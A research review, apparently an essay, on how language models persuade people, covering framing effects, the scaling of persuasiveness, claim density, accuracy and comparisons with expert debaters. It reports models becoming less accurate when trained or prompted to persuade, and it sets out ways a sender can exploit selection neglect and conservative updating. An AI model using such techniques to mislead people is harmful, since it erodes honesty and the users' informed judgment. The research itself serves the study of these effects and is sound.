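The size of the error matters to a sender who relies on such estimates. Suppose a model predicts that a framing will raise the judge's prior to 0.35, but it actually raises it to 0.32. If the prosecutor runs the investigation designed for 0.35, a "guilty" result leaves her belief in guilt at 0.47, which is too low to convict, so he wins no convictions. With the right estimate, he could have had defendants convicted 63% of the time, and with no framing, 60%. A careful sender would therefore design for a smaller shift than the model predicts.

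The facts didn't stay the same in either case study. Lilly's version of the profile says Jeremy has spent eight years helping families find homes in Boston's suburbs. He has eight years' experience, but his original profile doesn't mention suburbs or a focus on families. Lin also notes that the model wrote sentences for Henry that weren't in the profile. In the advertising study, the model's instructions said that withholding information can help, and the accuracy check allowed omissions. Patagonia's own text calls the jacket waterproof, but Claude's winning description never mentions waterproofing. The gains in both studies could therefore come from selective emphasis or invention, with wording contributing little.

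### Do people choose differently?

The best-known evidence for framing is Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 experiment, in which people's choice between two responses to a disease outbreak depended on whether the description counted lives saved or lives lost. Dütting and colleagues cite it as a motivation for their model, but it fits the model poorly because participants were told the probabilities and so had no unknown state to form a prior about. The wording seems to have changed how they valued the outcomes, which would violate a rule of rational choice other than Bayes' rule.

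A 2012 experiment by Ellingsen and co-authors, which Dütting and colleagues also cite, is a better match. They found that people played the same game differently depending on whether it was called the "Community Game" or the "Stock Market Game". They argue that the name changes players' beliefs about what others will do.

In a clean test of a model's framing, the model would write two versions of the same facts, each person would read one version, and researchers would record what that person believes or chooses. Each of the closest recent studies lacks at least one of these parts.

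*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) comes close to testing the two steps in Dütting and colleagues' model, although it doesn't describe the wording as written by a language model. Some participants saw a topic worded in favour and others saw it worded against. On two topics, penalty shoot-outs and weight-loss drugs, those who saw the favourable wording started out more supportive. The wording had no significant effect on how far people then changed their minds on any topic. This is roughly what we would expect if framing set the prior and ordinary updating followed. But people tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown, so the wording may have changed their first answers without changing their beliefs.

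The same study gives another reason to distrust a model's estimates of framing effects. In one comparison, people's beliefs moved by similar amounts under both wordings, 0.43 and 0.36. Claude Opus 4.6's simulation of these people predicted a shift of 0.50 under one wording and 0.13 under the other.

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) also tested students, who could open information cards before choosing between a safe option and a gamble. Choices made after opening at most one card differed by 19 percentage points between gain and loss wording, but choices made after opening more showed no clear difference. The students decided how many cards to open, so those who opened more may have been less affected by framing because they were more careful, rather than because of the information. Each topic also appeared in only one wording, so a difference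 between topics could look like an effect of wording.

The way a person words a question can also frame the answer. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) asked models for advice on high-stakes decisions, describing the same probabilities as gains, as losses or neutrally. Across 6,644 sets of answers, the most common change was from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording (1,301 times). Another 681 answers went from "yes" to "uncertain". Reversals between yes and no were uncommon. Human raters who didn't know which wording had produced which answer saw differences in how risky the choice sounded and how directive the advice was, but they didn't have to act on the advice. Someone who asks about the chance of losing her savings may therefore get more cautious advice than someone who asks about the chance of keeping them, even though nobody is trying to persuade either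 person.

Alessa and colleagues found that models also changed the tone of the source in 22% to 26% of their summaries of news interviews, depending on the model. Most changes were between neutral and negative, in both directions. Alessa and colleagues assume that a change of tone influences readers, based on Tversky and Kahneman's work. The Amazon summaries that Wang and colleagues tested influenced readers, but the positive and negative versions differed in content as well as wording.

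Models therefore change the tone of what people read, and wording can change people's answers. We can reasonably infer from these two findings that a model's wording changes people's decisions when the facts are the same, but these studies don't test this directly.

### Is wording ever free of information?

Someone could object that wording carries information by convention. A doctor may be hinting that she recommends an operation if she says that 90% of patients survive it, and that she advises against it if she says that 10% die. A patient who responds to the difference is then learning about the doctor's opinion, as a Bayesian should.

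Dütting and colleagues reply that their model allows for this. A framing may change the receiver's beliefs in a way that violates Bayes' rule, or the receiver may apply Bayes' rule using a shared convention about which words go with which states. Their theorems hold in both cases because they depend only on the resulting belief.

That is enough for the theorems, but it leaves open whether the sender is exploiting an error. To raise the judge's prior from 0.30 to 0.35, a phrase has to be about 1.26 times as common in descriptions of guilty defendants as in those of innocent ones. If prosecutors in general use the phrase at that ratio, the judge is right to respond to it when she knows nothing about this prosecutor. But he uses it in every case, so from him it carries no information. She reasons correctly from a false belief about how he chooses his words, like a home buyer who assumes that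 AI Realtor uses "bright" the way human agents do.

Such a convention may not last. If many senders used models to find the most favourable-sounding phrases, those phrases would become common whatever the true state, and receivers who noticed the change would stop responding to them.

Researchers could separate the two explanations with a version of the coin-flip test in which they tell a random half of the participants that a coin decided which wording they would see. If the gap between the wordings disappears in that half, the other participants were relying on a convention. If the gap persists, the wording is moving people who know it gives them no information.

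## How does persuasive power grow with model scale and training?

A larger language model tends to know more and write more clearly, so it should be more persuasive. Researchers measure size by the number of parameters, which are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, or by training compute, which is the amount of arithmetic used in the model's initial training on text. Training a model with ten times the parameters on the same text takes about ten times the compute.

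### One message from each of 24 models

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, tested 22 open models ranging from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. They trained all 22 further on the same 10,000 examples of instructions and good answers, so that differences in post-training wouldn't distort the comparison. They also tested two leading commercial models of the time, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, whose exact sizes are unknown.

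Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words for each of ten positions on US policy, such as abolishing the electoral college. In April and May 2024, 25,982 Americans gave their opinion on one of these positions. Before answering, some read a message from one of the models, others read a human-written message that had proved persuasive in earlier research, and a control group read nothing.

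A message from a model of average size moved agreement by 5.8 percentage points. The effect grew by 1.26 points for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of the parameter count, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.87. Going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters therefore adds about 2.9 points (1.26 × ln 10), as does going from 10 billion to 100 billion. Some models with only 7 to 13 billion parameters were about as persuasive as the commercial ones, and no model was significantly more persuasive than the human messages.

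Most of the larger models' advantage may have come from more consistently writing legible messages that stayed on topic and argued the assigned side. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each message one point for each of these three qualities. They estimate that models averaging 2 points or less persuaded nobody. Once they adjusted for this score, the link between size and persuasion shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. Message length, readability, variety of vocabulary, and moral or emotional language did not reliably predict which models persuaded people.

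Bocconi University, where one of the researchers worked, presents this as the explanation for the frontier models' advantage. The paper makes a weaker claim, because nobody assigned the scores at random. A model that stays on topic may also be better in ways the researchers didn't measure. If the explanation is right, there is little left to gain, since the commercial models already had perfect scores.

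The data also provide little evidence about much larger models. Hackenburg and colleagues compared several curves and found that one that levels off fit best. On that curve, a model with 30 trillion parameters would be only 1.25 points more persuasive than one with 300 billion. A power law, which keeps rising, would give a gain of perhaps 5 points, and extending the original logarithmic line gives 5.8. Yet when the researchers predicted each model's result from the others, the average errors were similar, at 1.40 for the curve that levels off, 1.47 for the logarithmic line and 1.51 for the power law.

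In an earlier version of the paper, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) claimed a "law" and predicted an imminent ceiling. In the published version, they dropped the word "law" and said only that the persuasiveness of single messages may soon reach an effective ceiling.

### Conversations with 19 models

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues moved from studying messages to studying conversations. They ran three experiments in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025, with 19 models and 707 political positions, balanced between left and right. The experiments had 76,977 participants in total, but 42,357 different people, because some took part more than once.

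Participants rated their agreement with statements about a policy from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations had to last between two and ten turns, and the average was seven turns over nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

Across 17 models without special training in persuasion, each tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a 1.59-point gain in persuasive effect (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). But this average combines two groups of models.

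Hackenburg and colleagues trained open models of different sizes on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations. Because the models all had the same post-training, differences in persuasiveness between small and large ones are much more likely to reflect scale. Persuasiveness rose by 1.83 points for each tenfold increase in scale (1.42 to 2.25).

The remaining models came with whatever post-training their developers had given them. Here the estimated gain was only 0.32 points, and the interval, from −1.18 to 1.85, is wide enough to include both no gain and the gain seen in the open models. Three of these models show why the relationship is so unclear:

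| Model | Estimated compute, relative to GPT-4o | Effect on agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 1 | 8.6 points |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 1 | 11.8 points |
| GPT-4.5 | 5.5 | 10.5 points |
| Grok-3 | 12 | 9.1 points |

Based on scale alone, Grok-3 should have been about 1.7 points more persuasive than GPT-4o. It was 0.4 points more persuasive than the older version of GPT-4o and 2.7 points less persuasive than the newer one. The compute figures are estimates by outsiders, but errors in them wouldn't explain the gap between the two GPT-4o versions, unless OpenAI also changed the size of the model.

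### What a logarithmic return means

With a logarithmic return, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, so each additional point costs more than the one before. Hackenburg and colleagues put the effect of a 2025 frontier model at 10.6 points. Extending their line for all 17 models gives:

| Training compute, relative to the 2025 frontier | Added compute at this step | Predicted effect | Range implied by the interval for the slope |
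|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 10.6 | |
| 10 | 9 | 12.2 | 11.7 to 12.7 |
| 100 | 90 | 13.8 | 12.7 to 14.9 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 15.4 | 13.8 to 17.0 |

Raising compute from 100 to 1,000 adds 1.6 points, the same gain as raising it from 1 to 10, but requires a hundred times as much additional compute. Doubling compute adds about half a point.

The line describes differences among existing models, so this table is not a forecast. Those models differed in more than scale. Developers changed their training methods while building larger models, and a newer model may persuade better or worse for reasons unrelated to its size. Future changes in training could outweigh or cancel all the gains predicted in the table.

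The line could also level off beyond the range that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, since agreement scores can't rise above 100. They saw no sign of this within that range, where a flexible curve predicted the results no better than a straight line on the logarithmic scale.

The slopes don't show that scale increases persuasion more in conversations than in single messages, though the conversation study suggests that it could. A tenfold increase in parameters added 2.9 points for single messages, while a tenfold increase in compute added 1.83 points for conversations between people and similarly trained models. Parameters and compute are different measures of size, however. The single-message study also included much smaller models, some of which struggled to stay on topic, and this makes its slope steeper.

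### Training, prompting and format

Several other changes made as much difference as a tenfold increase in compute, or more.

| Change | Effect before the change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the compute (predicted) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o | 8.6 | 3.1 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
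| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Giving the model personal data | 8.5 | 0.4 |
| Conversation in place of a message, GPT-4.5 | 6.9 | 3.6 |

The gap between the two versions of GPT-4o is 3.5 points if we also include conversations in which a reward model chose the replies. That exceeds the 3.2 points Hackenburg and colleagues predict from a hundredfold increase in compute. We can't tell which part of the training was responsible because OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about how the versions differ.

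Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade, using two methods. In one, open models learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added only 0.26 points, which could be chance.

The other method used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one the reward model scored highest. This worked well for the open models but added little for the commercial ones, perhaps because the commercial models' replies were more alike, which left less to choose from.

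With this method, Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, went from about 6 points to about 9, according to Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 preprint. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) quotes Hackenburg as saying that very small models can be fine-tuned to match massive proprietary ones. However, the small model improved because a version of GPT-4o chose its replies. The result shows that a small model can write persuasive replies if they are selected by something good at recognising them, but it leaves open whether a laptop-sized reward model could select them nearly as well.

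To test prompting, the researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight sets of instructions. With a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible, the effect was 8.3 points. With the most effective instructions, which were to present plenty of facts and evidence, it was 10.6. Instructions to appeal to the person's moral values, or to draw out her views before arguing, were less persuasive than the bare instruction. These techniques may work better for human persuaders, especially if people find a chatbot's empathy less convincing than a person's.

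Hackenburg and colleagues found that personal data made models only slightly more persuasive. They put people's initial views and reasons into the prompt, trained models on conversations that included personal details, and gave those details to the reward model. These methods increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average (0.22 to 0.64), and none increased it by more than 1 point. Most earlier studies of personalisation would have missed an effect this small.

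Conversations moved people further than 200-word messages from the same models, by 3.6 points for GPT-4.5 and 2.9 for GPT-4o. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found that neither interaction nor tailoring was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. That study was smaller, and reliably detecting a three-point difference takes about 1,100 people in each group, under the assumptions about spread used earlier.

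A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original shift in their views remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues used machine learning to predict which combinations of model, prompt, training and personal data would persuade best, then checked the results of 500 such conversations. The average effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conditions. Among people who had initially disagreed with the position, it was 26.1 points, compared with 15.2. The participants were paid, though, and many people would not otherwise choose to spend nine minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot.

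### More claims, but less accurate ones

The changes that increased persuasion tended to increase claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. Conversations averaged 5.6 claims overall and 22.5 in the most persuasive combinations. Comparing the eight sets of instructions, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that each extra claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points (0.23 to 0.38). Claim density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion across all conditions, and for 75% among the commercial models.

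This doesn't show that adding a claim causes a gain of 0.30 points, because the researchers randomised the instructions, not the claims. An instruction to use evidence may also make a reply longer, better organised or more confident.

GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of all 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and a claim counted as accurate if it scored above 50. By this measure, 81% were accurate. The ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages (correlation of 0.84), but the older GPT-4o wrote all of those messages, so the check doesn't cover the less accurate models.

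| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o | Up 3.5 points | Down 12.5 points |
| Instruction to use facts, newer GPT-4o | Up | 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions |
| Instruction to use facts, GPT-4.5, second experiment | Up | 56%, compared with 70% |
| Instruction to use facts, GPT-4.5, third experiment | Up | 72%, compared with 82% |
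| Reward model, open models | Up 2.3 points | Down 2.2 points |
| Imitating persuasive conversations, open models | No clear change | Up 4.9 points |
| Larger scale, same post-training | Up 1.8 points per tenfold increase | Up |

The loss of accuracy therefore came with training and prompting rather than with scale itself. Among open models with the same post-training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Among the commercial models, larger ones were not always more accurate. In the second experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-3.5, released over two years before GPT-4.5, had an error rate about 13 percentage points lower than GPT-4.5's.

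Even so, the most persuasive conversations contained more claims of both kinds, accurate and inaccurate, than the average conversation. Of their 22.5 claims, 30% were inaccurate, so they had roughly 16 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones, compared with about 5 and 1 in the average conversation. People in the most persuasive conversations may therefore have responded mainly to the additional true information.

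Hackenburg and colleagues lean towards seeing the errors as a by-product of persuasiveness rather than a cause of it. When they told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, it didn't become more persuasive. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, which is too small a change to show much about how false claims affect persuasion.

### The earlier picture of parity with humans

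The conversation study had no human persuaders, so its scaling results can't be used to compare models with people. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that made this comparison, with 17,422 participants and 12 estimates. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, which was not statistically significant. If answers typically fall 25 points from the average on a 100-point scale, that difference is half a point.

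The results vary widely between studies around this average. Hölbling and colleagues could explain most of the differences with a combination of the model used, the type of interaction and the subject, but none of these factors was significant by itself. With only 12 estimates, such a combination can appear to explain a lot by chance.

Their finding also comes from older models. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the newest model included was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. About 40% of participants were in comparisons using GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Seven of the 12 estimates came from single messages. Newer models have since outperformed expert human persuaders, as the next section describes.

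### Do larger models exploit biases better?

None of these experiments shows that larger models persuade better by exploiting the ways people depart from Bayesian updating. In the single-message study, larger models seem to have gained mostly by writing text that readers could understand and that argued the assigned side. A perfect Bayesian would also be more persuaded by a clear argument than by an incoherent one. In conversations, the larger open models made more accurate claims, as we would expect if they simply had better arguments. Appeals to moral values persuaded people less than facts did. Hackenburg and colleagues connect their findings to research that describes political persuasion as "quasi-Bayesian", because people change their minds most when they learn something new.

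This is evidence against the idea that larger models win through emotional or psychological tricks. It is much weaker evidence against selection neglect, which a persuader can exploit with accurate facts. A model that knows more has more favourable facts to choose from, and in the clue example, having more clues helps the prosecutor with both kinds of judge, but for different reasons:

| Judge | Guilty defendants convicted, 10 clues | 40 clues | Innocent defendants convicted, 10 clues | 40 clues |
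|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infers what is missing | 38% | 79% | 5.5% | 3.9% |
| Takes clues at face value | 99% | Almost 100% | 83% | Almost 100% |

A scaling curve averaged over all cases would rise for both judges. But when the prosecutor argues for the wrong answer, more clues help him persuade only the judge who takes them at face value.

Researchers could look for this difference by running the coin-flip test with small and large models that received the same post-training. If the larger models moved people further from the truth when arguing for false claims, that would suggest exploitation grows with scale.

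Exploitation is more likely to come from the reward model than from scale. The reward model was trained on how far people's opinions moved, so it would tend to favour any persuasive reply, whether the reply informed people or took advantage of a mistake. It also added only 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models' output. At 0.30 points per claim, that would account for about 0.35 of the 2.3 points it gained. The other 2 points or so must have come from something other than the number of claims, such as more relevant evidence, better answers to objections, or wording that made weak evidence seem strong.

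## Why do long, fact-dense conversations persuade more?

In the earlier conversation experiments, models that made more factual claims tended to persuade people more, but Hackenburg and colleagues hadn't varied the number of claims directly. A later paper, *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compares models with skilled human persuaders, then makes the models write as slowly and briefly as people do. It reports four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people.

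### Models against champion debaters

In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions, discussed it by text with a model or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was human. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers instructed the persuading models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to lead with information because that had worked best before. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic.

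Most of the human persuaders had good reason to try hard, because the best performer in every group except the ordinary online workers won £1,000. The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the ten topics themselves. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations in their career.

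| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect on agreement | Models' lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 3 hours of tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |
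| Professional canvassers | 19 | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The coaching tool let debaters talk to the model that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved someone, and see what the model would have said at any point. Afterwards, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. (The last column compares coached debaters with the models in the same experiment. On that basis, the gap before coaching was 6.0 points.)

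No individual human persuader clearly matched the models either. The best single estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, while the models averaged 13.9 in the first two experiments. The models' lead was larger among people who knew little about the topic (7.0 points) than among people who knew more (5.4), as we would expect if the models mainly supplied new information. But people who know little are also less able to notice what a persuader has left out.

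The set-up limited how much information the humans could put into a conversation, because they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of ready-made answers could include far more.

The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that success in studies like this hasn't translated into persuasion in the real world, because even a model that can win a debate can't make people listen to it.

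### Donations, and opinions months later

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. People talked for about ten minutes with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the model raised them by 21.3 pence, about three times as much. More people gave after talking to the model, and those who gave donated larger amounts.

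In the donation experiment, the model was told to explain what a donation achieves, not to provide information about an issue. The difference may matter, because *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation, across 15 conditions, between how far conversations moved attitudes and how far they moved behaviour. In one of its experiments, information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting people to sign a petition. So making more claims may help change opinions but not behaviour. The donation experiment can't settle this because it had no slower or less wordy version of the model for comparison.

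In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, 2,782 people rated the policies again. Among them, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9). The models' effect was still 1.5 points larger (0.5 to 2.4). After about four and a half months, people from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The researchers hadn't preregistered this follow-up.

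Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain as inattention or a wish to please the researchers. This is convincing for the 1.9 points that remained, but the 11 points that disappeared could include both answers people never believed and sincere changes of mind that faded when people forgot the arguments.

Psychologists expect opinions formed with little thought to fade sooner. If the models persuaded more than humans did because they sent text faster than people could question it, their effect should therefore have faded sooner too. At the follow-up, the models had kept 14% of their effect and the humans 5%, but the intervals are wide enough that either could have kept anything from almost nothing to about a quarter.

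### Making the models write like people

In the first experiment, debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the models wrote 294 words and replied almost instantly. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues held some models to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The models didn't follow word limits closely, so the researchers changed the requested length each day to bring the overall average to the target. For example, if the target was 51 words and replies averaged 60 words halfway through, they would ask for 42 words for the rest of the experiment.

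The limited models' lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (−1.7 to 1.6), and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

People's ratings suggest that the lost information mattered. On 100-point scales, they rated the limited models about 12 points lower both for the strength of their arguments and for how much they had learned from them. Ratings for feeling understood and for enjoying the conversation fell by only six or seven points, and people found the limited models more human.

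Participants were randomly assigned to the limited model, so the limit did cause the loss of persuasion. But it changed the length, speed and number of claims at the same time, so we can't tell which change was responsible. A longer reply can also explain a point properly or answer more objections.

The claim counts don't fit the results perfectly either. The coaching results imply that debaters made about 3 claims per conversation before coaching and about 4.6 afterwards, far fewer than the limited models' 12. The models gained 4.2 points when they went from 12 claims to 37. If equal proportional increases in claims produce equal gains, the limited models should have beaten the coached debaters by about 3.6 points, but they tied. Debaters may have chosen their claims better or had some other advantage that made up for having fewer.

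Hackenburg and colleagues' own analysis gives a similar hint. For a given number of claims, human persuaders were 1.4 points more persuasive than the models (−0.1 to 3.0). When the analysis leaves out the limited models, the humans were 0.9 points less persuasive (−3.0 to 1.1). Either difference could be due to chance.

### What can 13 averages prove?

Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 conditions from the study's first two experiments, some with human persuaders and some with models. They plotted each condition's average effect against its average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale. A straight line fitted to these points accounts for 89% of the variation in effect between conditions (R² = 0.89). When only accurate claims are counted, the figure is 75%.

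Claims explain 89% of the differences between the 13 conditions' averages, but they may explain much less of why one person changes her mind and another doesn't. Suppose the averages typically differ by 3 points, while people within each condition differ by 25. Claims could then explain little more than 1% of the differences between people.

The estimates are also uncertain because there are only thirteen points. If we treat the conditions as independent, the 95% interval is about 0.67 to 0.97 for the R² of 0.89, and about 0.36 to 0.92 for the R² of 0.75. So these averages are weak evidence that the total number of claims matters more than the number of accurate ones. The four human groups alone also give an R² of 0.89, but four unrelated points would fit a line that well about 6% of the time.

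No one randomised the number of claims, and the conditions with more claims also had different persuaders and longer messages. However, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words when the analysis included both. Hackenburg and colleagues also found evidence against some other explanations. Emphatic wording doesn't explain the models' lead, since the models used fewer intensifying words than people did. Human persuaders who relied on stories, values or open questions did no better than those who relied on facts.

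*Just the Facts* (2026) comes closer to testing this directly, using conversations in which models tried to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs. A model that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments did far worse than the others. A model told to be as brief as possible wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226 and made 17.7 claims instead of 26.2, but it was not detectably less persuasive. This suggests that models need facts to persuade people but may not need a very large number of them.

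The two studies are still compatible. At the rate implied by the limited models, cutting claims by a third should reduce persuasion by only about 1.5 points. That is small compared with the interval for the difference between the brief and normal models, which was more than eight points wide.

### Readers rarely noticed the errors

The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were just as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. Inaccurate and accurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion, which would explain why the total number of claims predicts persuasion better than the number of accurate claims alone. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

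An automated system found the claims and checked them by searching the web. Its mistakes would weaken any real correlation, so readers may have been somewhat better at spotting errors than the measured 0.05 suggests.

A reader who fails to notice errors can't take her feeling of having learned something as evidence that she did, though missing them doesn't violate Bayes' rule.

### What could the extra claims be doing?

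Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the link between claims and persuasion and say that their data can't distinguish between them.

Long, fact-dense conversations may persuade more because each claim adds a little to the case. A Bayesian would also add up the claims this way, provided that they were new to her and didn't overlap, and that she allowed for how the persuader chose them. A person who counts several claims in full when they all rest on the same source shows correlation neglect. Selection neglect means forgetting that the model could have picked its 37 claims from hundreds and left out those that weakened its case.

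People don't seem to have given every claim full weight, though. Coached debaters moved opinion by 9.7 points with about 4.6 claims, while the unrestricted models moved it by about 13.8 points with eight times as many. If people had treated every claim as equally strong and independent, the models should have moved them much further. The later claims may have been weaker, or people may have discounted or skipped them.

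Another possibility is that a persuader who makes more claims is more likely to hit on the one that matters to a particular person. Someone who worries about cost may ignore 36 claims and respond to the one about cost. If that fact is new to her and relevant, she is right to respond. But she should also take into account that the other claims failed to convince her.

Suppose a person starts out 50% confident that a position is right. Each claim made for it has a 10% chance of seeming compelling to her if the position is right and a 5% chance if it is wrong. She finds exactly one claim compelling.

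| Claims made | Chance of at least one compelling claim for a wrong position | Her belief if she forgets the other claims | Her belief if she counts them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 67% | 67% |
| 12 | 46% | 67% | 52% |
| 37 | 85% | 67% | 22% |

If a model makes 37 claims and only one is compelling, a listener should become more sceptical, because 37 claims for a correct position would usually include three or four compelling ones. If she remembers the compelling claim and forgets the rest, a persuader can convince her of almost anything by talking for long enough. This is similar to selection neglect, except that she has seen the evidence she is ignoring.

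Finally, people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one. This may be sensible with human persuaders, since someone defending a weak position in real time is likely to run out of things to say. But a model can produce dozens of claims for either side, and a Bayesian who knew this would learn nothing from the number itself. People who don't know this may still judge a model by a rule that is reasonable for humans, especially in this study, where nobody told participants that they might be talking to a machine that writes instantly.

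### An experiment to tell them apart

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to control which claims each person sees. They could find out which claim is most relevant to each person, then randomly assign people to see that claim alone or with additional material. Neutral text could keep the messages equally long. The table shows how each kind of reader should respond to the additional material, compared with seeing the most relevant claim alone.

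| How the reader responds to claims | Nine new, relevant claims | Nine restatements of the same claim | Nine accurate but irrelevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs each one correctly | More persuaded | No change | No change |
| Adds them up with correlation neglect | More persuaded | More persuaded | No change |
| Responds only to the best one | No change | No change | No change |
| Counts them as a sign of strength | More persuaded | More persuaded, if they look different | More persuaded |

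The first row assumes that the new claims are still good evidence after the reader accounts for how the persuader chose them. A reader who averages the claims instead of adding them up would be less persuaded after reading the irrelevant ones.

To detect selection neglect, which this design wouldn't do, the researchers could tell a random half of the participants how many claims are available on each side, without describing them. If the added claims had much less effect on that half, the other participants were reading too much into a one-sided selection.

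### Does it help to spread the evidence out?

A conversation also differs from a leaflet because its claims arrive a few at a time. A sender gains nothing from this with a Bayesian who knows how he chooses his messages, because he could produce the same final beliefs, with the same probabilities, by sending a single message.

A sender can gain from spreading information over several messages if the receiver is biased. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* describes a conservative receiver who, after each message, moves only halfway from her current belief to the correct posterior. States 0 and 1 are equally likely, and the sender wants her to put as high a probability as possible on state 1. With one message, he can't gain anything on average, because the probability she puts on state 1 averages 0.5 however he designs the message.

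Suppose he can send two messages, and the first reveals the state. If the state is 0, her belief falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and he stops. If it is 1, her belief rises to 0.75, and he proves it again. She moves half the remaining distance, to 0.875. Her average belief is now

$$\tfrac12\times0.25+\tfrac12\times0.875=0.5625$$

If he keeps repeating the proof whenever the state is 1, her belief in that case approaches certainty, and the average approaches 0.625. A more elaborate plan reaches about 0.635, and no plan can exceed 0.75. He gains by stopping early when the news is bad for him and repeating himself when it is good. A Bayesian would already be certain after the first proof, so repeating it would have no effect.

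The prosecutor can do something similar with a judge who moves only halfway to the Bayesian answer each time. With a prior of 0.3, his best single investigation convicts 43% of defendants. When it clears a defendant, her belief in guilt falls only to 0.15, so he can order a second investigation. If the second investigation returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and 3.1% of innocent ones, a "guilty" result raises her belief to exactly 0.5, and she convicts. This adds almost two convictions per 100 defendants, all of innocent people.

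The prosecutor could keep running investigations, but there is a limit to how many convictions he can win. Among innocent defendants, the judge's average belief in guilt can't rise above her prior of 0.3, so her belief can reach the 0.5 needed to convict in at most 60% of those cases. Even if every guilty defendant is convicted, the overall conviction rate can't exceed 72% (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6). This limit is above the Bayesian optimum of 60%, but he may not be able to get near it.

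Kobayashi shows that, under some technical conditions, the timing of evidence makes no difference in any persuasion problem if and only if the receiver's updating is divisible. Updating is divisible when two pieces of evidence lead her to the same belief whether she processes them together or one after the other. Grether's rule is divisible whenever *b* = 1, so a persuader gains nothing by spreading out evidence for someone whose only bias is over-reacting or under-reacting to it in Grether's sense.

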